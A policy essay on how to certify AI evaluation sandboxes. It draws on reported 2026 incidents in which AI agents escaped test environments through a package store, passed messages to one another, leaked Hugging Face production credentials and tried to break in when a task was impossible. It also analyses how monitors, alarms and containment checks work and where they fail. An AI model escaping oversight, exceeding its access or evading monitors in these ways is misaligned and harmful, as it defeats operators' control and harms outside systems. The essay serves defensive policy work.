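| **Logging** | The record is stored outside the sandbox, where the model cannot change it | Compare the record with a known series of commands |
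| **Shutdown** | Any successful outside connection stops all runs automatically within a minute. Staff need written approval to restart them | Stage an escape without warning the staff on duty |

OpenAI's environment would have failed at least the requirements for outbound traffic, credentials and separation between runs. Loading all the packages in advance is one way to do without outside connections. The security company Straiker says its own test system does this and starts every attempt with a new virtual machine, storage volume, network identity and set of credentials. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that at least one company considers the requirement practical.

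Keeping the provider's credentials away from the model is also feasible. In METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox never receives a key. The requirement for outbound traffic is much harder to write if a test needs access to some outside sites. Hawk can limit a sandbox to named sites and to requests that only fetch information, but METR warns that even the address in such a request can carry data out.

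Under the shutdown requirement, the first decision about whether to stop a run would be automatic rather than left to staff, who at OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. An automatic stop would sometimes interrupt a harmless test, wasting a few hours of computing time.

### Four levels and the evidence for each

The four levels sketched here are also illustrative. Every environment has to meet the same requirements at every level, and a higher level requires stronger evidence that it meets them. An operator therefore could not reach a higher level by leaving out the package store.

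| Level | Who examines it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1, self-checked** | The operator | Automatic tests before every run, in which attempts to reach an outside address, another run and the log all fail, and the stop control works |
| **2, independently tested** | An accredited laboratory | The laboratory repeats those tests itself, checks a full list of components for known flaws, and stages one escape that staff must detect and stop |
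| **3, attacked** | A laboratory with experience of attacking sandboxes | The laboratory sees the design, source code and configuration. Human experts and the strongest available models attack the environment for several weeks. The laboratory also has to find most of a set of faults that somebody else has planted |
| **4, safe with one part broken** | Two laboratories working separately | Each laboratory takes full control of one component at a time and still cannot get out |

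The evidence should match the claim, and the name of the isolation technology does not count as evidence. The AI Engineer website recommends writing a sandbox's contract as enforceable claims, and pairs each with its evidence. For example, the evidence for a claim that no direct network traffic leaves the sandbox is a test in which the sandbox blocks an attempt to send some.

Level 1 costs little and would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. Level 2 would catch most of the ordinary mistakes that laboratories already find in other products. Laboratories could automate part of the work at level 3 with a benchmark AISI introduced in March 2026, which measures whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes.

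Level 4 exists because examiners are bad at finding unknown flaws. Examiners assume that the package store has one, start with control of the store, and test what they can do from there. At OpenAI, the examiner would have been on the internet immediately. Passing would usually require two independent barriers, such as a virtual machine on a network with no physical connection to the outside. This level therefore changes the design as well as the depth of examination, much as the highest EALs do. A model might still break two parts in succession, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to exploit a chain of less severe flaws.

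### Scoring the model as an attacker

The Common Evaluation Methodology, Common Criteria's handbook for examiners, scores an attack by adding points for five factors. Attacks that demand more of the attacker get more points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| **Time** | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
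| **Expertise** | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| **Access to the product** | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| **Equipment** | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with partners only under a nondisclosure agreement. Access is easy if the attacker needs fewer than ten samples of the product for less than a day, moderate if the attacker needs fewer than 100 for less than a month, and difficult beyond that.

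The total determines how much attack potential an attack requires, and a product can pass an EAL only if it resists every attack that requires no more than the potential set for that level.

| Total | Attack potential required | Highest EAL a product can reach if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL5 |
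| 25 or more | Beyond high | EAL7 |

In a generic attack, someone with control of a sandbox finds an unknown flaw in the package store and uses it to reach the internet. Suppose a human expert would need three weeks (120 working hours), an ordinary computer, and some restricted knowledge of how the operator has connected the store. The attack would score 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 4 for access and none for equipment. The total is 17, so the environment could still reach EAL4.

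Now suppose the model is as skilled as the expert but works five times as fast, in 100 copies. Some of the work has to happen in order, because nobody can exploit a flaw before finding it. If that part is a fifth of the job (24 hours) and the copies can divide the other 96 hours evenly, the attack takes

24 ÷ 5 + 96 ÷ (5 × 100) = 4.8 + 0.2 = 5 hours.

The time score falls from 4 to 0, and the access score from 4 to 1. Most of the five hours is work that the copies cannot share, so using 1,000 copies instead of 100 would save only about ten minutes. Speed matters more than the number of copies here, though the number would matter more for a search that could be fully divided among them.

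| Factor | Human expert | Model, expertise counted | Model, expertise free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **10** | **4** |
| **Highest EAL** | **EAL4** | **EAL3** | **None** |

The last column reflects a disagreement that a scheme would have to settle. One reason to keep the 6 points for expertise is that the attack takes just as much skill whoever carries it out. But the table gives those points because experts are scarce, and if a model has the skill, so does every copy of it. The second argument seems stronger, since the tester has supplied the expert. On that view, the same software that could earn EAL4 against a human attacker could not earn any level against the model.

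The result also depends on the assumed speed. OpenAI's agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet by 26 May, two weeks after the first known message in the store. They were also working on other tasks, so this is weak evidence of how fast they could have been. If the attack in the example took the model two weeks, the total would be 15 if expertise counted, the same rating as for the human expert, or 9 if expertise scored zero. How the scheme treats expertise would then matter more than how it estimates speed.

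Applied literally, the table can even rank attacks in the wrong order. It treats an attack that needs at least 100 samples of the product as difficult because a human attacker would have to obtain them. The tester sets up the model's sandboxes and provides them, but an examiner who counted the sandbox of each copy of the model as a separate sample would still give the model 10 points for access and a total of 19, making its attack look harder than the human's.

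Access is still the factor the tester controls best. The five-hour attack fails if runs are limited to four hours and no run can build on what an earlier one learned. Agents that leave notes for one another remove that protection, because each can start where the last one stopped. Short runs also make a capable model look weaker than it is, which works against the purpose of the test.

### Tying a level to a model's capability

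AISI's toolkit advises more secure sandboxes for more capable models and for tests with higher stakes. Turning this advice into a rule is difficult because nobody knows how capable a new model is before the test.

One option is to assume the worst and start a new model at level 4, offline. The tester would move it to a less restrictive environment only after seeing the results. Level 4 suits a first test because its evidence depends less on the attacker's skill. The examiners have already given themselves control of one component, so it matters less whether the model could take control of it. A low score alone would not justify the move, because the model may have lacked a tool it needed or held back on purpose.

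A certificate could also state a capability ceiling. It might read, for example: "Containment level 3, offline configuration, for models with a hacking horizon of up to 28 hours at 50 million tokens per task, valid until 30 June 2027." Twenty-eight hours is twice the horizon that AISI measured for the leading models at that budget, so the ceiling would cover them until their horizon doubled.

The ceiling has to specify both the token budget and the harness. Without a specified budget, an operator could keep an outdated certificate in force by measuring new models on a small budget, which shortens their horizon. A better harness could take a model past the ceiling without any change to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that harnesses are becoming more important for cyber security.

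Broad bands of skill would be simpler than a ceiling in hours but would soon stop being useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Computer Weekly reports that a model has already completed an expert task, defined as one that requires up to ten years of human experience. A certificate for "expert" models would therefore put today's best models in the same band as much stronger ones.

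Whatever the measure, the certificate has to expire much sooner than the five years that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 allow. According to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. Six months seems a reasonable starting point for levels 2 and 3. Some events should end a certificate early:

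- a model exceeds the ceiling
- a model escapes from any environment with the same design
- the operator changes the harness in a way that clearly improves the model's results

If the software has not changed, a laboratory could renew a certificate by keeping its earlier review of the design and repeating only the attacks, using the newest models it can get. That might take weeks rather than a year. The laboratory would need access to unreleased models, which developers may be reluctant to give, and somewhere safe to run them.

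A ceiling cannot remove the circularity completely, because the tester finds out that a model is above the ceiling by running it in an environment certified only for weaker models. A wide margin makes this less likely to happen, and starting at level 4 reduces the danger if it does.

The problem will spread beyond the largest companies. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A university group or a small testing firm may need by summer the same environment that a leading developer needs this winter. They could probably afford level 1 but would struggle to pay for level 4.

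### Isolation and realistic tests

The most restricted environment is often a poor place to measure hacking, so AISI deliberately allowed internet access in July. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluations, with more security work to do.

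Isolation can distort a test even when the task doesn't require internet access. Hackers commonly begin with a port scan, which checks a computer for services that accept connections. According to METR's documentation, in one of Hawk's most isolated configurations a proxy accepts every connection before it has reached the destination, so a scan finds every port open. A model that concludes there is a service on every port will be wrong because of the sandbox.

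Another configuration of Hawk can also slow tasks down, because it records each program before letting it start. On half a processor core, METR measured about 35 program starts a second with the recording and about 410 without it. An attack that needs thousands of short commands in sequence could take nearly 12 times as long and run out of time. Parallel work slows down much less, so the distortion varies by task.

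If an operator forgets to allow a site that a task needs, the strict setting makes connections fail inside the test, and Hawk doesn't report an error. Anyone who reads only the score can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or the site was blocked.

Comparisons with people also become harder. Hawk cannot run its human tests at its strict setting, because people have no way to log in. Testers may therefore measure the model in one environment and the human experts in another. Time horizons depend on how long people take, so a difference between the environments could bias the time-horizon estimate.

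Testers can recover some realism by putting copies of useful websites inside the environment, or by giving the model fetch-only access to a few named sites. Both options leave the model with less internet access than a real attacker has. For high-risk runs, METR recommends having a person approve the model's actions as it works. This would allow a wider connection but remove much of the speed advantage that makes a model dangerous.

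A sensible compromise might be to run most tests offline at a high assurance level, then repeat a small sample with controlled internet access and a person watching. The difference between the two scores would show roughly how much isolation lowers a model's performance. If a model scores 40% offline and 55% in the supervised sample, a developer whose safeguards depend on a 50% threshold should not rely on the offline figure. A high offline score is good evidence that a model is dangerous, since it succeeded despite the restrictions, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

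## Certifying the software, the organisation that runs it, or each run

An assurance level describes an environment as it was when a laboratory tested it. But most of the 2026 failures came from how people set an environment up, what they allowed it to do, or how they responded when something looked wrong.

### What a product certificate would have caught

Suppose that each environment had held an ordinary product certificate before its incident, covering the software in a stated configuration.

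| What went wrong | Where | Would the certificate have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in a shared service | OpenAI's package store | Only if the store was in scope and the laboratory found the flaw |
| Unknown flaw in the victim's system | Hugging Face | No |
| Misconfiguration | Irregular; apparently Frontier Security | No, unless the software refuses to run with that setting |
| Credential used to pass messages | OpenAI's package store | Only if the requirements covered messages between runs |
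| Open internet access misused | AISI | No |
| Warning not acted on | OpenAI | No |
| Task the model could not solve, or thought it could not | OpenAI; some of AISI's runs | No |

Certification had its best chance of working on the package store, but even there the odds were poor. A laboratory assessing the store would have needed to find at least four flaws, because OpenAI's timeline shows agents using that many between 26 May and 13 July. If the laboratory had an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all four would have been 41%. Cutting the store's internet connection would have been more reliable than searching the store for flaws. No certificate for OpenAI's environment could have covered the flaws at Hugging Face, which were in another company's systems.

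Misconfiguration is harder for a certificate to catch because the laboratory never sees the customer's installation. Under Common Criteria, the laboratory follows the vendor's installation instructions and confirms that they produce a secure setup. Irregular's software could have passed that check, and its staff could still have left the internet connection on. If the software were required to test its own connections and not start when one is open, starting with an open connection would be a fault in the product, and a laboratory could test for it.

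AISI's case shows why looking for mistakes is not enough. On 7 July, three weeks before its incident, AISI published an account of how it had used leading AI models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. But the internet access that agents later misused was intentional, so such a search would not be expected to flag it. The right tool was fine-grained network controls, which AISI used in all its other evaluations but had decided not to use in the one where the incident occurred.

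The alarm at OpenAI on 27 June went off as it should have. Even if a laboratory had tested and passed it, the on-call staff would still have been free to let the run continue.

A containment certificate also does not cover impossible tasks, although they gave agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI had this problem before ExploitGym. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the package store to get them. Testers write new tasks all the time, so a laboratory's check of one set would soon be out of date.

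### Accrediting the operator

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It is used by laboratories that test drinking water, analyse blood samples for the police, or examine products under Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Applied to AI, it would cover whoever runs the capability evaluations, such as Irregular, AISI or a developer's own testing team.

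An accreditation body sends assessors, normally including an expert in the type of test. They interview staff, watch them carry out a test, and trace past reports back through the records. Under international rules, on-site assessments can be no more than two years apart, and a full assessment cycle can last no more than five years. Some bodies visit every year. The laboratory also has to audit itself between visits.

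Several of the standard's requirements match what went wrong in 2026 surprisingly well.

| What the standard requires | What an assessor could have asked |
|---|---|
| The laboratory and its customer agree on what the test involves and write it down | Where did Irregular and Anthropic record whether the model would have internet access? |
| Staff check equipment before returning it to service | How did OpenAI test the rebuilt package store before it resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July? |
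| Staff approve, document and test changes to software settings | Who approved the network setting at Irregular? |
| The laboratory defines who can halt faulty work and who can restart it | Who could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, and on what grounds? |
| The laboratory checks its results, including against those of other laboratories | Has anybody else run these tasks on the same model? |

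Asking these questions might have exposed the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, since neither company could have produced an agreed answer. It would have helped less on 27 June, because a laboratory can have a clear procedure for stopping work and still decide not to stop.

The last requirement is the most useful for measurement. Laboratories commonly compare results by testing the same item and calculating

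z = (laboratory's result − agreed result) ÷ expected spread.

By convention, a z score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and 3 or more is a failure. For example, a model might score 60% on sound tasks but 47% at a laboratory where 22% of the tasks are broken. If the other laboratories agree on 60% and the expected spread is 5 percentage points, the faulty laboratory gets a z score of −2.6 and has to look for the cause. But if every laboratory uses the same broken tasks, they all report 47% and the comparison doesn't reveal the fault. Laboratories would therefore need to compare different sets of tasks as well. Governments have some experience of working together on this. In July 2025, AISI reported on an international joint test of AI agents.

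The standard is much less useful for containment. Its 2005 edition explicitly excluded safety requirements for running a laboratory, and the current edition, from 2017, is still mainly about whether results are valid. It therefore works well alongside Common Criteria, which suits containment but offers little for scoring.

Accreditation also works best in fields with agreed methods, which dangerous-capability testing does not yet have. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says that AISI is not trying to make them compulsory. Until such standards exist, an assessor would mostly check whether a testing firm follows methods it wrote itself.

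Assessors can also miss bad work when the paperwork is good. In 2017 British police disclosed that staff at Randox Testing Services, an accredited forensic laboratory, were suspected of manipulating data, which put about 10,000 cases in doubt. Assessors see only a sample of a laboratory's records, and the laboratory usually knows when they are coming.

### Licensing the site

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, such as the Ebola virus, have stricter oversight. In the US, two government departments run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers every site that keeps any germ or toxin on its list. The program inspects each site before granting or renewing its registration, which lasts up to three years, and can also inspect unannounced. Each site names a "responsible official" who answers for its compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The site must practise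 its emergency plans every year and report any theft, loss or release immediately.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would apply part of this approach to AI. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI models, based partly on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies.

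The duty to report would probably have made the biggest difference in 2026. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell an inspector in late May, when its staff first saw agents on the internet, someone without a deadline to meet could have asked what the agents were doing. A named official would also have helped on 5 July, when the people leading the response did not know what their colleagues had already seen. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, goes a small way towards this because it is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

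The biological system has well-known weaknesses, and most of them would carry over:

- **Sites outside the rules.** GAO reported in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Those that worked only with unlisted germs did not have to register.
- **Incidents that nobody reports.** In 2016 GAO looked for cases in which laboratories had failed to kill a germ completely before treating it as harmless. The programme knew of 10 since 2003, and GAO found another 11.
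- **Inspectors with divided interests.** GAO pointed out in 2017 that the departments running the programme also had laboratories of their own registered under it.

The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright, a British site that a research institute shared with a vaccine company, shows how little a licence can guarantee. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from old drains. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not settled who would pay, and the ministry that licensed the site also funded research there. A shared drain that nobody is clearly responsible for is much like a shared package store, or a network setting that two companies understood differently.

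The other accident came to light in 2015. Dugway Proving Ground, a registered US Army site, had spent more than a decade sending out anthrax samples that its staff wrongly believed were dead. Staff had tested the samples before shipping them, but the tests were not sensitive enough to detect the few surviving spores.

The comparison with biology is also limited because a biologist usually knows which germ they are handling and can look up the containment level it needs, whereas a tester may learn how dangerous a model is only by running it. Unlike a germ, a model might also be able to read the site's emergency plan.

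AI developers have started to impose something like private licences on the firms that test their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that the company has asked every outside organisation to commit to before testing an unreleased model with reduced hacking safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, what it expects on credentials and monitoring, and when a tester must stop. Such conditions can take effect in weeks, without a new law. But they give a developer power over the testers who are supposed to judge its models independently, and nobody imposes them on the developer's own tests.

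### Checking each run

A program can try, just before each run, to do the things that should be impossible:

1. It tries to contact an outside server, owned by the tester, from every part of the environment that the model could use. The server should receive nothing.
2. It does the same from a computer that is allowed to connect. This time the server should receive the message, which shows that the probe works.
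3. It checks that the forbidden attempts set off the alarm and that the stop control ends the run.
4. It carries out a known solution, to make sure that the task can be solved.

The second step is easy to forget. Without it, a broken probe looks exactly like a sealed network.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation. The environment is to have no outside connection except to the model, and the access keys for that connection are to be kept outside the environment. Such a check would almost certainly have caught the open connection at Irregular. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable.

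A simple connection test would probably not have caught the flaws at OpenAI. On 6 July, after staff had rebuilt the package store, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Anyone running such a test that day would have concluded that the store was safe, but agents got through it by another route on 8 July. As with the anthrax samples, the test could rule out only the problems it was able to detect.

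Anthropic's approach is to have the model under test look for a way out of the sandbox before the evaluation. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, internet access is disabled, and ideally it all happens inside a second sandbox. This is a more realistic test than a laboratory's examination, because the attacker is the model that the sandbox has to contain. But the tester has to trust the model to try hard and to report what it finds.

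Anthropic has also changed how it writes prompts. Testers should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. If somebody has left the connection on, the instruction still applies, but a false claim that there is no access may lead the model to conclude that real websites are part of the exercise. The Australian guidance is right to warn against relying on prompts alone, but wording them this way takes no extra work.

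### Monitoring a run and stopping it

Anthropic's new monitor checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has concentrated on getting staff to respond. Its monitors check the models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify someone within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Paged staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers.

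The pause rule may be the most valuable of these repairs because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong before letting it continue. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents had been on the internet since 8 July, but OpenAI's staff had received earlier warnings too, so the page would have helped only if the pause rule had also been in force.

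An hour can still be too long. On 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's systems to reveal production credentials at 04:38 and had posted them for other agents by 05:04. A notice sent after 30 minutes would have been too late to stop the credentials from being shared. Blocking steps like these is much better than alerting someone to them.

Automatic blocking and paging both depend on a low false-alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a batch of 5,000 runs, staff have 50 false alarms to check. At 30 minutes each, that takes 25 hours, which a small team can manage. If the monitor wrongly flags 10%, the checks take 250 hours, and a firm with 72 hours to finish would need more than three people working around the clock. Staff under that pressure will probably start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

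Anthropic has already done something similar. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and required each repaired environment to be "re-certified" internally before it could return to training. This is probably the closest thing so far to large-scale certification of AI environments. But Anthropic later discovered that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. A separate company-wide drive to tighten security, which also began in April, missed evaluations, especially outside ones.

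Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many of the techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. A scheme that only monitored each run would therefore depend on the part most likely to get worse.

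### Continuous testing and the cost of repairs

OpenAI plans to test its research environments continually instead of once. It is developing tools that use its own models to look for flaws in the software, the shared services and their configuration. Automatic probes will check that the controls still work, and decoys will raise an alarm if an agent touches them. OpenAI's existing security teams are doing the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards having AI agents attack the environment continuously.

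If this testing works, it would address the main weakness of a product certificate, that it describes an old version. It could find a new flaw days after an update rather than at the next examination, and it would also catch settings that people change between examinations. The drawback is that OpenAI would be marking its own work with its own models. The research model behind most of the July attack had been trained while the improvised message board was open, so a model from the same family might not report such a channel. An outsider could use planted faults to measure how well the testing works.

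OpenAI based its other repairs on the assumption that some part of the environment will fail. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, and no compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. The incident provides some evidence for this approach. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outer network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet, and it got out only through the package store.

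These repairs caused delays that a competitive company would rather avoid. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one stage of training for models that OpenAI meant to release. In August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and had to move a significant number to better environments first. AISI paused its riskiest tests for about two months. So the organisations with the strongest reasons to hurry accepted delays of weeks, but only after something had gone wrong.

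### How the approaches compare

| | Time | Cost | Easiest way to game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product certificate** | Often a year or more | Often $200,000 or more | Leave the risky service out of scope | Settings, permissions and decisions |
| **Accredited operator** | Probably months at first, then a visit every year or two | Mostly staff time, spread over many tests | Keep good records and prepare for the visit | Unknown flaws, and lapses between visits |
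| **Licensed site** | Probably years, if it needs a new law | Inspections, background checks and secure facilities | Do the work somewhere the rules don't reach | Unknown flaws, and incidents nobody reports |
| **Checks at each run** | Minutes beforehand, then continuous | Little for the tests, a lot for staff on call | Weaken the tests or dismiss the alerts | Unknown flaws, unless the monitor notices their use |

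The times and costs for accreditation and licensing are rough guesses, since nobody has tried either for this purpose.

Staff are the largest expense in checking each run. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. This would be a tiny expense for a leading AI company, but it could be a large share of a small testing firm's payroll.

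Checks on each run are the fastest and would have helped with the most causes. They are also the easiest to game, because the operator designs them, carries them out and reads the results. A developer in a hurry could drop a test that keeps failing. Accreditation is a reasonable remedy. If the software records each check automatically and the operator cannot edit the record, an assessor can pick 50 runs at random and see whether the tests took place, what the results were and how long staff took to respond.

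### Certified software as a base

There are good reasons to keep product certification, even though it would have caught little in 2026 and the money could go to monitoring instead.

Operators differ widely in skill, and few could properly examine a virtual machine or a network gateway. A laboratory can examine these components once for all operators. Operators and their assessors can then concentrate on what differs between sites, such as the tasks, permissions and people on duty.

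A sound base also limits the damage from mistakes made on top of it, which matters a great deal because people will keep making configuration errors. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise of anything outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling. However, this is one company's search of its own records, and the models may not have tried very hard to break out.

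The best argument for certifying the software is that it can make the other checks harder to skip. Certification could require an environment to test its connections before each run, not start if one is open, record the result where the operator cannot change it, and stop automatically if nobody answers an alarm. A laboratory can test whether the software does all of this. The certificate still would not cover what Irregular's staff do on a particular day, but the software would prevent them from starting a sealed test while the environment is connected to the internet.

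A workable combination might therefore look like this:

- A laboratory certifies the parts that change slowly, which are the sandbox barrier, the gateway, the log and the stop control.
- An accreditation body visits the operator at least once a year, inspects a random sample of runs, and checks who may grant internet access or restart a stopped test.
- The software tests itself before every run, and a monitor blocks forbidden actions during it.
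- The operator reports every escape to an outside body within a day or so, including those that do no harm.
- Only tests with the safeguards off and a highly capable model need a licensed site.

AISI's decision to leave internet access enabled would have been the hardest of the 2026 failures for this combination to stop. No component was faulty, and the staff had the authority to make the choice. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default, and an assessor could ask to see that reason. But an assessor who visited in spring might have accepted the access, because AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. The live monitor would then have been the best remaining chance of stopping the failure.

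The combination would also leave many testers dependent on one certified gateway, much as smart cards depended on the faulty Infineon library. Two or three competing products would reduce this risk, but each would need its own examination.

Small testing organisations might gain the most from the arrangement. A university group cannot have someone on duty every night to answer alarms, but it could use a certified environment that ends the run if an alarm goes unanswered.

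## Who would require certification and who would carry it out

No AI law or code of practice in force in December 2026 requires developers or testers to certify an evaluation environment, and no organisation appears to offer such a certificate. The closest requirement applies when a US agency runs tests on a system that holds classified information. The commercial security products in that system need certificates under NIAP's programme, but the environment as a whole does not. Private contracts might require certification, but companies rarely publish them. The conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI have described for outside testers concern working practices, not certificates.

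### What the existing rules cover

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them and time to test them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. It proposes three levels of access, the highest of which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings and train it further. An evaluator with the highest level of access could still run the model in an insecure sandbox, such as one with an open internet connection.

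The US framework for testing how well AI models can hack is also voluntary. It follows from an executive order of 2 June, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed it on time. According to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they come with rules for the test environment.

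A separate White House accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September, deals more with how companies oversee their models. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has no penalties for missing a deadline. By the end of December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Control standards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could presumably check evaluation environments too, but they would have no agreed standard for doing so.

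American states have focused on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies. These policies typically set capability thresholds, so a company with a faulty harness could fail to notice that its model had crossed a threshold and still not break any rule about harnesses.

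The UK has no legislation on the safety of the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and enforceable containment. AISI is not a regulator, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it cannot compel companies to share their models.

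The official text that most resembles a set of requirements is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Published in October by three US agencies, it covers both training and testing. Several of its ten practices address what went wrong that summer:

- Operators should use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible, and restrict agents to the intended channels of communication.
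- Any network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.
- People and AI systems should attack the controls before anyone relies on them.
- After an incident, operators should verify and strengthen containment before they restart the agents.

The broad definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside. The actions of OpenAI's agents in May would probably have met it. One of the practices is to notify the government.

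But the practices are voluntary and, like the Australian guidance in *Securing AI testing environments*, have no assurance levels. Nobody certifies operators who follow them.

### Proposals that come close

AISI published its plan for best practice after the British prime minister promised in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. Formal standards might follow. The delay has a downside, but it also has an advantage, because a standard written in early 2026 might well have accepted open internet access for hacking tests. AISI itself considered that risk acceptable until July.

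*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal that names no author, would move faster, with government agencies publishing its hazard levels within six months. These draw on biosafety levels and the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would have full access to the companies' facilities and models, so they could inspect a sandbox while developers were still using it.

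This framework assigns the hazard level to the model. An environment's assurance level could be one of the safeguards, so that developers could test a level 3 model only in a level 3 environment. This has the same circularity as a capability ceiling. Nuclear regulators mostly avoid that problem because they can find out what material a facility will hold before it opens.

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need special treatment and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models first. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the US programme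 for approving cloud services. The same arrangement could work for evaluation environments, though the proposal does not cover them.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. It matches six kinds of access that outside testers can have to a model with seven kinds of risk, such as model theft and stolen credentials, and assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. The paper appeared in May, before most of the incidents had come to light, and none of its risk categories is specifically about a model that breaks out by itself. Still, a written division of responsibilities might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

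Three bills in Congress could also lead to certification. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
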